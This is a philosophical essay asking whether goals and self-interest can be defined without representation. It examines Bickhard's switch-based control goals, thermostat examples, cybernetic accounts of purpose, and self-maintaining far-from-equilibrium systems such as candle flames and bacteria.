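# Must goals and self-interest be represented, or can they be defined before representation?

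## What is the question, and why does it look circular?

Philosophers of mind and of biology ask how goals relate to representation. A representation here is a state of a system that presents the world as being some way and can therefore be wrong. For example, a driver's belief that the tank is half full is false if the tank is empty. Goals seem to involve representations too, since a driver who wants petrol has some idea of petrol. But people also say that a bacterium seeks food and a thermostat aims at a temperature, though neither seems to have any idea of its goal.

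Whether such goals are real matters to anyone who hopes to explain representation through something simpler. The explanation has to cover error, and goals are the obvious source of a standard for error. But if every goal is itself a representation, the explanation is circular. Bickhard (1993), in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, saw this danger and looked for a kind of goal that involves no representation. Vehkavaara (2003), in *Natural self-interest, interactive representation, and the emergence of objects and Umwelt*, adopted much of Bickhard's theory and concluded that one can define function, self-interest and goal before representation, without circularity.

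### Goals, functions, norms and interests

A goal is an end that a process works toward and may fail to reach. A shopper who goes out for milk has a goal, and the trip fails if the shop has run out. She also represents her goal, in her head or on a list. A goal is represented when some state inside the system stands for it. The question is whether a system can have or serve a goal without any such state.

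Blood clotting is a good candidate for a goal-directed process without representation. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) treat it as having a goal, stemming blood loss, and as able to go wrong by starting too late or blocking an artery. They chose it partly because nobody credits the clotting system with beliefs or desires. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that an injury exposes, rather than to the injury itself.

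Hill and colleagues complain that writers treat "goal-directed" and "having a goal" as interchangeable. They want to describe goal-directed activity without deciding whether the organism must also have a goal, or an intention, that explains it. This is partly because biologists are still investigating the mechanisms behind such activity. A bird might build its nest by following simple rules, or it might draw on memory and learning. A philosopher who counts nest-building as goal-directed only if one of these mechanisms produces it has prejudged the research. The same caution applies to representation, because defining "goal" as "represented end" settles whether goals must be represented without any study of organisms such as bacteria.

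A function is what a part or process does, or is supposed to do, for a system. The heart's function is to pump blood. A heart serves that function while it pumps and still has it after it stops, which is why a stopped heart counts as a failed heart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the similar example of a damaged pineal gland, which may have the function of secreting melatonin even though it no longer can.

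A function implies a norm, which is a standard by which something counts as success or failure. A timetable, for example, is the standard by which a bus counts as late. A norm need not be moral or, for Vehkavaara, conscious. It also need not tell anyone what they ought to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, philosophers who base theories of mental content on biological functions usually regard the norms of function as descriptive.

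Finally, self-interest is the stake a system has in its own continued existence. A system can have this stake without thinking about it, as a sleeping person has a stake in breathing. Vehkavaara extends the idea well beyond people. He attributes "natural self-interest" to any system that persists only while energy or matter flows through it and that helps keep itself going by its own activity, such as a candle flame. This is a surprising use of the word "interest", and much of the later argument depends on whether such systems literally have interests.

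### The circle

With these terms in place, the difficulty takes five steps.

1. A state is a representation only if it can be wrong.
2. It can be wrong only against some standard.
3. The standard is a goal: the state is wrong when it misleads the system about how to get what it is after.
4. A goal is an end that the system represents.
5. So an account of representation in terms of goals already takes representation for granted.

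The conclusion is consistent, because goals and representations could both exist and always occur together. But if goals are already about something, starting with them doesn't explain how a piece of matter can be about anything.

The link between representation and error is the least disputed part. Many philosophers regard a capacity for misrepresentation as essential to representation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with leaving it out using the "crude causal theory", on which a mental state represents whatever always causes it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and forms the belief that cats usually cause in her. She has surely made a mistake. But the crude theory has to count the fox among the causes that fix what the belief means, so the belief means "a cat or a small fox" and is true. The same reasoning makes any would-be error true. A theory of representation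 therefore needs a way to separate the causes that fix a belief's meaning from those that don't, which a list of causes does not provide.

Vehkavaara argues that this something must be a goal because, without a goal, norm or purpose, nothing could make an interpretation good or bad, or distinguish it from a merely physical process. The system must also be able to miss the goal. Barandiaran and Rama make this point in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* when they discuss attractors, the states toward which a system tends to evolve. If a goal were simply an attractor, whatever state an agent ended in would have been its goal, so no agent could ever fail, and the primary goal of living things would be to die, since that is how they end up.

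So a goal is more than the place where a process stops, which makes the fourth step tempting, because a representation can pick out an end that never comes about. Representation also deals with an old puzzle about causes, since milk the shopper has not yet bought cannot move her legs but a present thought of milk can. Hill and colleagues observe that explanations of goal-directedness commonly appeal to something like human intentions, beliefs or desires. That may well be right for shoppers, but the circle needs the stronger claim that it is right for every goal.

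The parties to the dispute avoid the circle by rejecting different assumptions. Bickhard and Vehkavaara keep goals as the standard for judging representations but deny that a goal has to be a represented end. Barandiaran and Rama agree with them, holding that the norms that shape behaviour need not be "explicitly encoded" and rest on the organism's maintenance of itself. Defenders of the selection account deny that the standard has to be a goal at all. On their view, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured its ancestors, and a representation is in error, roughly, when something has gone wrong relative to such functions. A selection theorist can therefore accept that all goals are represented ends and still avoid the circle.

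The circle remains for philosophers who insist that goals must be represented and have no other standard to offer. They should stop trying to explain representation by goals, though they could still hold that the two arise together or explain both by something else.

### Where the problem comes from

Bickhard seeks a naturalistic theory of representational content, one that explains in terms acceptable to natural science what makes a representation of a dog represent a dog rather than something else or nothing. His theory, interactivism, holds that representation arises from a system's indications of which interactions with its surroundings are possible and how each would end.

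Bickhard has a special reason to avoid circularity, because it is his main charge against other theories. Most theories, he argues, treat representations as encodings, like Morse code. Three dots stand for the letter S only because someone already understands "S". Encodings get their content from other representations, so they cannot be where content begins. Bickhard concedes that the obvious way to understand a goal is as a representation of the conditions to be met, but says that relying on this notion would make his own account circular. He therefore asks for "a more primitive, non-representational, conception of goal", and proposes a kind of switch that works without anything standing for the goal. He allows that goals may depend on representations once a system has them, but his explanation starts with goals that do not need them.

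Bickhard also identifies a second circle, which a theory can fall into even if it escapes the first. Any physical process has countless effects. If an observer chooses which of them count as functions, then function depends on the observer's mind, and the theory was meant to explain minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise states that functions cannot depend on anything with aboutness if they are to ground the aboutness of mental states. The non-representational goal therefore needs a standard that does not depend on an observer. Bickhard looks for it in processes that help to sustain themselves.

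Vehkavaara came to the problem from biosemiotics, which describes living things, even single cells, in terms of signs and interpretation. He wanted a basis for these terms that did not attribute human or animal cognition to every organism.

Vehkavaara states the thesis in his discussion of error, where he writes that goals or interests "do not have to be represented in the system". He supports this with two cases. A mechanical thermostat has no goal of its own, though the person who uses it does have one. A bacterium's ultimate interest is to maintain itself, and nothing in the bacterium represents that interest; whether it has succeeded depends on whether it lives or dies.

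The thermostat is the weaker of the two cases. It shows that a goal can govern a device without being represented in it. But the temperature is a goal because a person wants the room warm, and that person presumably represents a warm room, so a critic can reply that the representation has only moved from the device to its owner. Vehkavaara's thermostat therefore cannot break the circle alone, whatever one thinks of Bickhard's switch. The bacterium has no owner. It still has to be argued that the bacterium really has an interest in staying alive, and that this interest sets a standard without anyone representing it. If both are true, the fourth step is false and an explanation of representation has at least one place to begin.

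### Three senses of "first"

The claim that goals or interests come before representation can mean three things, which are easy to confuse. It can mean that we can define an interest without mentioning representation. It can mean that interests help explain how a state can represent anything, correctly or incorrectly. Or it can mean that interests existed before representations did.

Something can be prior to representation in definition, in time or in explanation, and none of these guarantees the others. One can define a bacterium's mass without mentioning representation, but nobody thinks that mass explains representation. Storms presumably existed before bacteria, but that alone is no reason to think storms help explain how bacteria represent things. Something can also explain representation without coming before it in time. Suppose the first thing with any interests was a cell that could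 already represent its surroundings. Its interests and representations would have begun together, but its states could still have been right or wrong because of its interest in surviving.

Authors differ on this too. Bogdan (1994), in *Grounds for Cognition*, puts goals first in explanation. He argues that organisms need information because they must guide themselves to their goals, and that they have goals because their genes program them to maintain and replicate themselves. Because this account traces goals to genes, it does not need goals that existed before life. Bickhard wants his framework both to analyze representation and to explain how it evolved, and he treats these as separate tasks. In a later summary, *The interactivist model*, Bickhard (2008) again describes representation as emerging in a particular kind of function.

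Vehkavaara claims all three kinds of priority. For definition, he says that one can describe natural self-interest and function as properties of certain physical systems, without referring to life or signs. For explanation, he says that the norm of interpretation makes interpretation possible. He finds some support for this ordering in Charles Peirce, the American philosopher whose theory of signs underlies much of biosemiotics. Peirce's classification of the sciences places the study of norms and ideals before the study of signs, so the study of signs depends on the study of norms but not the reverse. Vehkavaara grants that the classification doesn't establish which came first in the history of the universe.

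Vehkavaara's claim that interests came before representation in time needs a separate argument. It goes against the usual view in his field, biosemiotics, that life, signs and everything else the field's basic concepts describe began together. He argues that if chemical systems that maintained themselves far from equilibrium existed before life, such as the self-sustaining networks of reactions that the biologist Stuart Kauffman describes, then those systems had interests of their own, although they were not alive and did not represent anything.

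This argument rests on a premise about early chemistry and a more doubtful one about what it takes to have an interest. Vehkavaara adds that these early interests played no part in cosmic evolution until systems appeared that could switch between ways of maintaining themselves, and he allows that there is still some point in calling the matter a chicken-and-egg problem. The claim about time is therefore the weakest of his three, but his reply to the circle does not need it. If interests and representations turned out to have begun at the same time, he would have to give up the chronology but could keep the order of definition and explanation.

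## Can a thermostat have a goal without representing it?

Bickhard needs a goal that nothing in the system represents, and he defines one using a switch. Suppose that a switch, A, can start a process, B. The surroundings influence A's internal state, which determines what A does next. A either starts B, which may later return control to A, or passes control to something outside the pair. Bickhard counts A and B together as a goal-directed system, and its goal is the condition under which A passes control outside the pair.

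Bickhard says one process "controls" another if the first's course or outcome influences the second's course. This doesn't require a command or a message, so a tap controls a hose in this sense. He adds, following the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, that A can make no more difference to B than A's own variety allows, so a switch with two positions can only sort its surroundings into two kinds.

Bickhard says the case is clearer if B tends to bring about the condition that ends the loop, but he doesn't require this. A only has to switch one way if the condition holds and the other way if it doesn't. The condition is internal to A, and the outside world matters only through its influence on A, so nothing in the system has to describe the outside world.

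The design resembles the test-operate-test-exit loop, or TOTE, which the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed in 1960 as a basic unit of behaviour. In their example, a carpenter tests whether a nail is flush with the wood, hits it if it isn't, tests again, and stops when it is. Bickhard keeps the loop, but his "test" is only the switch going one way or the other. It involves no comparison with an idea of the goal, whereas one would naturally suppose that the carpenter compares the nail with an idea of a flush nail.

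### A thermostat over ninety minutes

Bickhard's own example is a thermostat, which he calls a trivial case. Its bimetallic strip is made of two bonded metals that expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends and opens or closes an electrical contact. Suppose the contact closes at 19 °C and opens at 21 °C, and the room gains 4 °C an hour with the heating on and loses 2 °C an hour with it off. The strip and its contact are A, and the heating is B.

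| Minutes | Room | Contact | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 °C | opens | goes off |
| 30 | 20 °C, falling | open | off |
| 60 | 19 °C | closes | comes on |
| 75 | 20 °C, rising | closed | on |
| 90 | 21 °C | opens | goes off |

The room takes an hour to cool by two degrees, and the heating takes half an hour to warm it up again. The owner would say that the thermostat keeps the room at 20 °C, which raises the question of where, if anywhere, the device represents that temperature.

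The room passes through 20 °C twice in each cycle, and the switch does nothing either time. The contact is open as the room cools and closed as it warms, so its position doesn't distinguish 20 °C from other temperatures between the two switching points. The strip's bend tracks the room's current temperature, not its target temperature, and the particular bend it has at 20 °C doesn't affect the heating. The room averages 20 °C over the cycle, but no part of the device measures averages. The dial may have a "20" on it for the owner to read, but the cycle would continue if someone scratched it off.

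The only serious candidate for a represented goal is therefore the position of the contact relative to the strip, which determines the two switching temperatures and so the 20 °C midpoint between them.

Bickhard's control goal for the thermostat is the opening of the switch contact, which ends the loop. The contact normally opens at 21 °C, but the goal is neither 20 °C nor 21 °C, because the condition is internal to the switch. If someone holds a match under the strip in a freezing room, the contact opens and the heating stops. By the switch definition, the system has reached its goal, even though the room is still cold and the owner would disagree.

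The system can still miss its goal. Suppose the weather is so cold that the room loses 1 °C an hour even with the heating on. The contact stays closed and the heating runs continuously, but the room cools to 12 °C. The exit condition hasn't changed, because a warm strip would still open the contact. So a control goal need not be the state in which the process ends up. This avoids the problem with treating every attractor as a goal, which equated the two.

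### Purpose as negative feedback

Fifty years before Bickhard, the founders of cybernetics tried to find a definition of purpose that would cover both machines and animals. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal. By a goal they meant a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but the work led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between how things are and how they should be.

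This works through negative feedback, in which the object's distance from its goal at a given moment controls what it does next. A target-seeking torpedo corrects its course this way. According to the essay, not every machine is purposeful. A clock has a purpose for the person who made it, but its movement has no specific final condition. A gun can be fired at random, so reaching a target isn't intrinsic to how it performs.

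Rosenblueth and colleagues also compared a machine's errors to a medical condition. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly, overshoot by more in the other direction and miss the light altogether. Some patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, do much the same when they lift a glass of water to drink. Their hand is steady at rest but swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. This suggested to them that the cerebellum controls feedback in purposeful movement. The example also gives their argument some support, because the same analysis explains how purposeful behavior succeeds and how it fails.

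They also answered the puzzle of how a future goal can cause present behaviour. They thought teleology had been discredited because people took it to involve causes that come after their effects. Feedback involves no such causes, because each correction responds to an error that already exists.

Their definition is nonetheless loose, as they admitted. They described behaviour from the outside, by an object's relation to other things, and deliberately left out its internal organisation. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noticed that because they counted any change of an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, a still object behaves whenever the things around it move.

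Taylor's more damaging objection concerned goals that do not exist. A prospector who digs for gold in a hill that contains none plainly has a purpose, but there is no gold for the digging to be correlated with or to send back the "signals from the goal" that the feedback account requires. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler pressed this problem and added another, that the account allows too many goals. When a cat catches a mouse, it also reaches a definite relation to the mouse's tail, the skirting board and the spot where the mouse was standing. We can't tell from the cat's final position which of these it was after.

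Bickhard's switch handles the missing goal well because the exit condition is a condition of A, which A can have whether or not anything ever satisfies it. The loop therefore doesn't depend on a relation to an absent object. A machine that digs until a sensor detects gold has a control goal even in a hill without gold, just as a thermostat has one in a house too cold to heat.

The switch rules out many surplus goals, but not all of them. When the room reaches 21 °C, the owner relaxes and the butter softens, but neither is the control goal. An experiment can show this, because if someone softens the butter without warming the strip, the heating stays on. But such an experiment only shows what affects the switch. In an ordinary room, warm air, a warm strip, a bent strip and an open contact all occur together. Asked which of them is the goal, Bickhard can only name the internal condition. That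 is enough for his purposes, but it does not explain how a goal could be a warm room rather than a bent strip. The digging machine has the same problem, since its loop would also end if someone put a gold ring on the sensor.

Taylor restated negative feedback, without mentioning a goal, as a case in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. This seems to fit a marble in a bowl, which rolls back when pushed up the side and settles at the bottom wherever it is released. But few people want to say that the marble is trying to get to the bottom.

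The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude cases like the marble in a bowl by requiring that the variables involved be independent of one another, apart from the arrangement that makes the system goal-directed. The laws of physics allow the heating in a room at 19 °C to be on or off, and it takes a thermostat to link the heating to the temperature. But the marble's distance from the bottom of the bowl already determines the force that pulls it back. I doubt that this requirement is enough, because the bowl is an arrangement too. A bowl of another shape would give a different force at the same distance, just as different wiring would give a different response at the same temperature, so the result of Nagel's test depends on which parts of the set-up one holds fixed.

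Barandiaran and Rama still treat goals as attractors, though only transient ones, and tie them to how an organism maintains itself. That excludes the marble, but also the thermostat. The switch definition separates the marble from the thermostat more simply, because gravity acts on the marble all the time and nothing turns it on or off.

The definition does seem to cover some unlikely systems, such as springs that flow intermittently. In these springs, water collects in an underground chamber until it rises over the bend of a natural siphon, which then drains the chamber until air gets in. The siphon looks like a switch, the draining like the process it starts, and an almost empty chamber like the exit condition. I see nothing in the definition that rules this out. If so, a system needs very little to have a control goal, and finding one doesn't show that anything has gone well or badly for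 the system. Bickhard doesn't claim that it does, since he bases the norm that separates success from failure on something else.

### Does the set point represent the target?

The best case that a thermostat represents its goal starts with the dial that most thermostats have. Turning the dial from 20 to 23 °C moves the contact, so the strip must bend further to open it, and the two switching temperatures rise to 22 and 24 °C. Each target has its own contact position, which stays the same even when the room is at 12 °C. The position therefore stands in for a temperature the room does not have and guides the heating toward it, which is much of what people want from a represented goal.

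The case that a device represents its goal is stronger when the device has a separate reference signal. *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989) describes a comparator, which computes the difference between a reference signal and a sensory signal. A digital thermostat does something similar when it subtracts its sensor reading from a stored number. The reading corresponds to the current temperature, and the stored number corresponds to the target temperature. If the reading represents a temperature, it seems arbitrary to deny that the stored number does too.

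Bickhard would reply that correspondence is too common to establish representation. Every lawful regularity provides countless examples, and it usually takes an observer to pick one out and call it a representation. The contact's position also varies with the owner's fuel bill, but nobody thinks it represents the bill. This reply is fair but incomplete, because the set point also guides the heating toward a particular temperature, and the fuel bill plays no such role. Those who think the set point is a representation can therefore appeal to guidance as well as correspondence.

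A better test is whether the set point can be wrong. A cold room doesn't by itself make it wrong, just as an empty fridge doesn't make a shopping list wrong. But if the set point stands for a target, that target should be distinct from the condition at which the loop happens to stop. A shopper with "milk" on her list may come home satisfied with a carton of cream, but the list shows that she made a mistake.

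Suppose a thermostat's dial is set to 20 °C, but someone has knocked the contact, so the heating goes off at 25 °C. The thermostat is faulty by the standard of the numbers on its dial, which the maker put there for the user. Without those numbers, it is a thermostat with a higher set point. A digital thermostat has the same problem. If its sensor reads four degrees too high, a stored "20" will hold the room at about 16 °C. The stored number could stand for 20 °C, which the device fails to reach, or for whatever temperature makes the sensor read 20, which it does reach. Which one it stands for depends on the designer's intentions, not on the circuit.

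It would be easier to settle whether a thermostat's set point represents a temperature if the set point did more than control one switch. Suppose a controller also used the stored number to work out how early to start the heating and how much fuel to order. The number would then have to suit several purposes at once, which would be some reason to say that it stood for a temperature and wasn't merely part of the switch. The reason would be stronger if the controller could detect a mismatch between the number and the room, for example with a second sensor, and correct itself without the owner's help. An ordinary dial thermostat does none of this, so I would describe its set point as an adjustable part of the switch, and treat a stored number with many uses as a borderline case.

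Bickhard could keep his definition even if he lost the argument over the digital thermostat, because he needs only one goal-directed system without a represented goal. A thermostat with no dial seems to be one. Its maker fixed the contact at the factory, so the target never varies and nothing in the device varies with it.

A determined opponent can say that the fixed contact represents its one target too. After all, it would be strange if a thermostat stopped representing its goal when somebody painted over the dial and jammed it. But the same reasoning applies to a fuse, whose thickness fits the current at which it should melt, and to a doorstop, whose position fits the angle at which the door should stop. At that point "represents" means little more than "causes things to stop there". The claim that goals must be represented would survive, but only because it had stopped saying anything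 that Bickhard denies. (Some theorists also argue from theorems that control requires a model, which is a separate route to the same claim.)

### Beliefs about the room

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) went further and ascribed beliefs to thermostats. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he considers one much like the device above, which switches one degree either side of its setting. On his first description, it can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and it has the goal that the room should be OK. On his second, it has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, which restates the set-point theory. McCarthy finds it unclear which description is better, though he would ascribe beliefs about the actual temperature if he wanted to consider errors in the thermometer.

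McCarthy's reasons are practical. He considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so conveys the same information as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone predict or repair the machine. When it was too hot upstairs in his house, he could ask whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve, and neither thermostat was mistaken. McCarthy concedes that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a simple thermostat to understand it, and says he chose the example partly to provoke.

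In a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, the philosopher John Searle presents McCarthy's claim that thermostats have three beliefs as his favourite exaggerated claim on behalf of computers, though he admires McCarthy's courage. Elsewhere Searle argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that gives beliefs to thermostats is thereby false. In his view, we talk about thermostats as if they had beliefs, much as we say that a plant is thirsty.

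Daniel Dennett's view was closer to McCarthy's. He held that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour one can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. But he noticed that little ties a thermostat's states to temperature. The same mechanism, attached to a float and a valve, would control the water level in a tank. As the system gains senses and ways of acting, fewer interpretations fit, and it becomes more reasonable to say that its beliefs are about rooms and heat. On this view, the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree, though it is very large.

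McCarthy, Searle and Dennett disagree about whether a thermostat has beliefs, but none of them shows that it contains a represented goal. McCarthy comes nearest, yet he says that ascribing a sentence to a machine doesn't assume that the machine represents that sentence. He thinks a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold without understanding "too cold", because the structure of the phrase belongs to our language. Someone could accept all his ascriptions and still find no part of the device that stands for the target. Searle can accept control goals without changing his position, because Bickhard's switch isn't meant to be a mind. Dennett's point about the water tank is the most fundamental. Like the example of the match under the strip, it shows that the switch's behavior doesn't determine what in the outside world that behavior is about.

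### Whose goal is it?

Vehkavaara says that a thermostat has minimal representations, but not of its goal. Its sensor enters one of two states, depending on whether the surroundings are below or above the set temperature, and each state indicates an action, switching the heating on or off. In his view, that is enough for the thermostat to represent its environment as one of two types. It doesn't represent temperature, which is our concept and not the thermostat's.

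Vehkavaara admits that attributing representations to a thermostat stretches the idea of representation beyond living things. He accepts this because it clarifies how a thermostat differs from a bacterium. Both have minimal representations, but they differ in the goals those representations serve. Such a goal doesn't have to be the system's own. The thermostat has an assigned goal, which people build into it for their own purposes.

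Vehkavaara says the goal isn't also the thermostat's because a thermostat doesn't have to work in order to exist. One left in a drawer will still be there in ten years. On this view, a goal is a system's own if the system's continued existence depends on pursuing it successfully. He allows that there may be indirect exceptions, since owners throw out broken thermostats and makers wouldn't produce thermostats they didn't expect to work. But in those cases the thermostat's existence depends on what people want from it.

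A harder case is a remote weather station whose thermostat warms the battery that powers it. If the thermostat fails, the battery freezes and the station shuts down, so the thermostat seems to have something at stake in its own performance. I think Vehkavaara would still say it doesn't, because the station stays intact after it shuts down and a technician can revive it with a new battery. A bacterium, by contrast, falls apart if it stops working for long enough.

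A machine also does not acquire goals of its own by becoming part of someone who has them. Vehkavaara suggests that we can regard devices as extensions of their makers or users, and he finds this especially natural for an artificial device that takes over the work of a failing organ. The patient's life then depends on the device, but the device would survive the patient's death.

Vehkavaara says that purposes built into a structure may go on having effects after the builder has disappeared. If a family leaves for good and forgets to turn off the heating, the thermostat will keep the empty house between 19 and 21 °C for as long as the fuel lasts. The control goal is unchanged, though nothing in the house is better or worse off for being warm. Whether there is still a goal in any further sense depends on the family's past intentions, and whether relying on those intentions makes the account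 circular again is a separate question.

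## Why could staying far from equilibrium be a standard of success?

Bickhard needs systems for which success and failure differ even when no owner cares about the result, which is not true of the thermostat in the empty house. He looks for them by asking what keeps a thing in existence.

### Rocks, vats and flames

Bickhard thinks the world consists of processes, not of unchanging particles. If so, change is normal, and we need to explain how anything lasts. He describes two ways that things can last.

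An atom lasts because breaking it up takes energy, just as it takes energy to knock a ball out of a well. A rock is stable for much the same reason. A rock sealed in an empty box will still be the same rock in a million years, even if it settles into equilibrium, the state in which differences in temperature, pressure and chemistry have evened out and nothing flows any more.

A candle flame in a sealed box goes out when the oxygen runs low, and a cell in a sealed box starves. Flames and cells are far from equilibrium, so they last only while energy or matter flows through them, and they end when they reach equilibrium. The atoms in a flame change constantly, so what lasts isn't a particular piece of matter. Bickhard points out that a flame can also survive being carried somewhere else on its candle, which changes the air that feeds it.

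A system can depend on a flow without being able to fail. A chemist can keep a mixture in a vat far from equilibrium by pumping in fresh chemicals. If the pumps stop, the reaction dies down, but the mixture hasn't failed at anything, because nothing it did was keeping the pumps going. Vehkavaara therefore denies that systems maintained entirely by something else have a natural self-interest. He also denies it of rocks and other systems in an energy well. They last whether or not their activity succeeds, so only an observer could say what success would be.

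Unlike the vat, a flame supplies part of what it needs to keep burning, and it can supply too little. Someone can smash a rock, but the rock's survival doesn't depend on anything it does.

### How a candle keeps burning

Heat from a match melts some of a candle's wax, which soaks up the wick, turns to vapour and burns. The flame's own heat then melts more wax, vaporises what the wick draws up, and keeps the vapour hot enough to ignite. The hot gas also rises, carrying off the waste and pulling in fresh air from below. Bickhard calls such a system "self-maintenant" because its own activity contributes to the conditions on which its existence depends.

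Each contribution works only in the right surroundings. In *Function, Anticipation, Representation*, Bickhard specifies that the flame's air supply depends on an ordinary atmosphere and gravity. On a space station, hot gas doesn't rise, so oxygen reaches a candle flame only by diffusion, and the flame becomes dim, blue and nearly round. Water puts a flame out by removing heat faster than burning can replace it. Bickhard calls the conditions under which a process succeeds its "dynamic presuppositions". When they don't hold, the flame's activity fails to keep it going, though the flame assumes nothing about them.

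When the wax runs out, a candle flame can't do anything else to keep itself going. Other systems can change what they do. A bear keeps itself alive in summer by foraging, which works only if there is food to find. In winter there is little food, so the bear hibernates, which works only if it has stored enough fat. Bickhard calls a system "recursively self-maintenant" if it can switch between ways of maintaining itself as conditions change. His own example is a bacterium that swims when it is heading toward more sugar and tumbles when it is heading toward less.

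Bickhard counts a change in behaviour as a switch of this kind only if the system has some way of telling one condition from another and some way of changing its processes to suit. A flame that gets less wax burns smaller and so needs less wax, which may prolong it, but nothing in the flame stands apart from the burning to control it. He adds that the machinery for switching has to last longer than the individual switches. A bear's nervous system and glands, for example, are still there after the bear wakes up. So recursive self-maintenance requires lasting parts, and Bickhard uses those parts to explain how something can have a function that it fails to perform.

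### Serving a function and having one

Bickhard's basic notion is serving a function. A process serves a function for a system if it helps keep that system going. The flame's draught serves a function for the flame by bringing in oxygen. Function is therefore relative to a system, and the same process can be functional for one system and harmful to another. Bickhard's example is a parasite's heart, which serves a function for the parasite but not for the host.

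This covers a heart that pumps, but a stopped heart contributes nothing and still has the function of pumping. Defenders of the selection account explain that by the heart's ancestry, while Bickhard explains it by what the rest of the body needs now.

The body's cells need food and oxygen, which blood can deliver only if it circulates. Blood circulates only if something in the heart's position pumps it. So delivery presupposes circulation, and circulation presupposes pumping, where "presupposes" again means only that one process can't succeed unless another does. On this account, a part has a function if other processes in the system presuppose that it will make a certain contribution. When the heart stops, the brain survives for a few minutes and still needs oxygen, so during those minutes the heart has a function that it isn't serving.

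The account gives sensible results in several cases. The heart's thumping has no function in the body, because no other process needs the noise. A preserved heart in a museum has none either, because it no longer belongs to a living body. Breathing requires oxygen in the atmosphere, but the atmosphere has no function in the body, because Bickhard confines functions to conditions that other parts or processes of the organism create or maintain.

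A more awkward case is surgery in which surgeons stop the patient's heart and a machine provides the circulation the cells need. If having a function depends only on what the other processes need at the moment, the heart seems to lose its function when the machine starts and regain it when the machine stops. One could say instead that the heart keeps its function because bodies of this kind normally depend on their hearts, but then the function depends on more than the present state of this body. Bickhard objects to the selection account on the grounds that only present states can have effects.

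Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, accept something like the second answer. They judge a part dysfunctional relative to a class of systems and to one of the ways members of that class can maintain themselves. The issue remains open. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, treats malfunction as a test of whether functions involve norms at all, because a theory must allow that a part can keep operating but do so badly. He offers an alternative to the leading organisational theory of malfunction, which Saborido, Moreno and Mossio developed.

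### From function to interest

Vehkavaara derives natural self-interest from this account of function. Anything that helps to maintain a system is functional for it, and a self-maintaining system far from equilibrium falls apart unless its own activity provides some of that help. The system therefore has an interest in maintaining itself, which Vehkavaara specifies as an interest in surviving through its own activity, not by any means whatever.

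Everything before "therefore" is physics and a definition of function. The conclusion could be a new name for the dependence that the physics describes, or the further claim that something is at stake for the system. Vehkavaara's argument supports the first reading, because it doesn't show that a flame loses anything by going out, beyond ceasing to exist.

Vehkavaara doubts that the universe has a self-interest, even if it is far from equilibrium, because it is hard to see how it could fail to maintain itself, and without possible failure there is no criterion of success. He also holds that if part of a system is itself far from equilibrium and maintains itself, it has its own self-interest, which can conflict with that of the whole. He suggests that cancer might be an example.

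Staying far from equilibrium sets a limit that a system mustn't cross, but it doesn't specify a best way to stay within it. If a system fails to maintain itself, how it failed makes no difference to it, since whatever it was doing has ended. Vehkavaara calls the meaning of total failure "absolute". But a system can succeed in many ways. An animal threatened by cold can migrate, dig a burrow, produce more heat or hibernate. The first two change its surroundings and the others change the animal, and each leaves it with different needs. For example, an animal that digs burrows needs soil it can dig.

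It also matters whose end counts as absolute failure. A Pacific salmon dies soon after it spawns, which looks like failure if the system is the individual salmon. Vehkavaara says that the line of descent fits his idea of a living system better than the individual organism does, so absolute failure would be the extinction of the line. This makes the salmon's death less puzzling, but it also means that the interest no longer belongs to the individual, where most people would look for it. A line of descent is also a much less obvious example than a fish of something that acts to keep itself going.

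Some living things also fit the physical half of the definition poorly. Certain bacteria form spores that can lie dormant for years with almost no metabolism. For a while, at least, a spore in a sealed tube is more like the rock than the flame. Yet it would be odd if the bacterium had an interest in surviving, lost it on becoming a spore, and regained it when it became active again. The biologist Terrence Deacon has proposed a simple chemical system, the autogen, that behaves similarly. Its molecules help to make one another, and a by-product of the reaction forms a shell that encloses them and stops the reaction. If the shell breaks near a fresh supply of raw materials, the molecules spill out, the reaction resumes and a new shell forms. The reaction and the formation of the shell each stop the other before its materials run out or scatter.

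Bickhard says that living systems can't be isolated "for long", which leaves room for dormancy. A dormant spore accumulates damage that it can't repair until it germinates. The natural solution is to apply the standard to the whole cycle of growth and dormancy, which does need energy and materials from outside. But then living things are not distinguished from rocks by a flow of energy at every moment.

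### Why should lasting count as success?

A sceptic can accept every fact about what keeps a flame alight and still ask why going out is a failure rather than just the end of the burning. Bickhard himself says in a note that stability isn't normative, and describes it as the property relative to which function emerges. Contributions to a system's stability are functional relative to that stability, and they affect what happens next in the world.

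But one can relate a process to any of its effects. Burning wax helps the flame to last, and it also helps to blacken the ceiling. A smoky wick is a good one relative to that second effect. If stability isn't a norm in itself, it isn't obvious why contributing to it should create a norm when contributing to a blackened ceiling does not.

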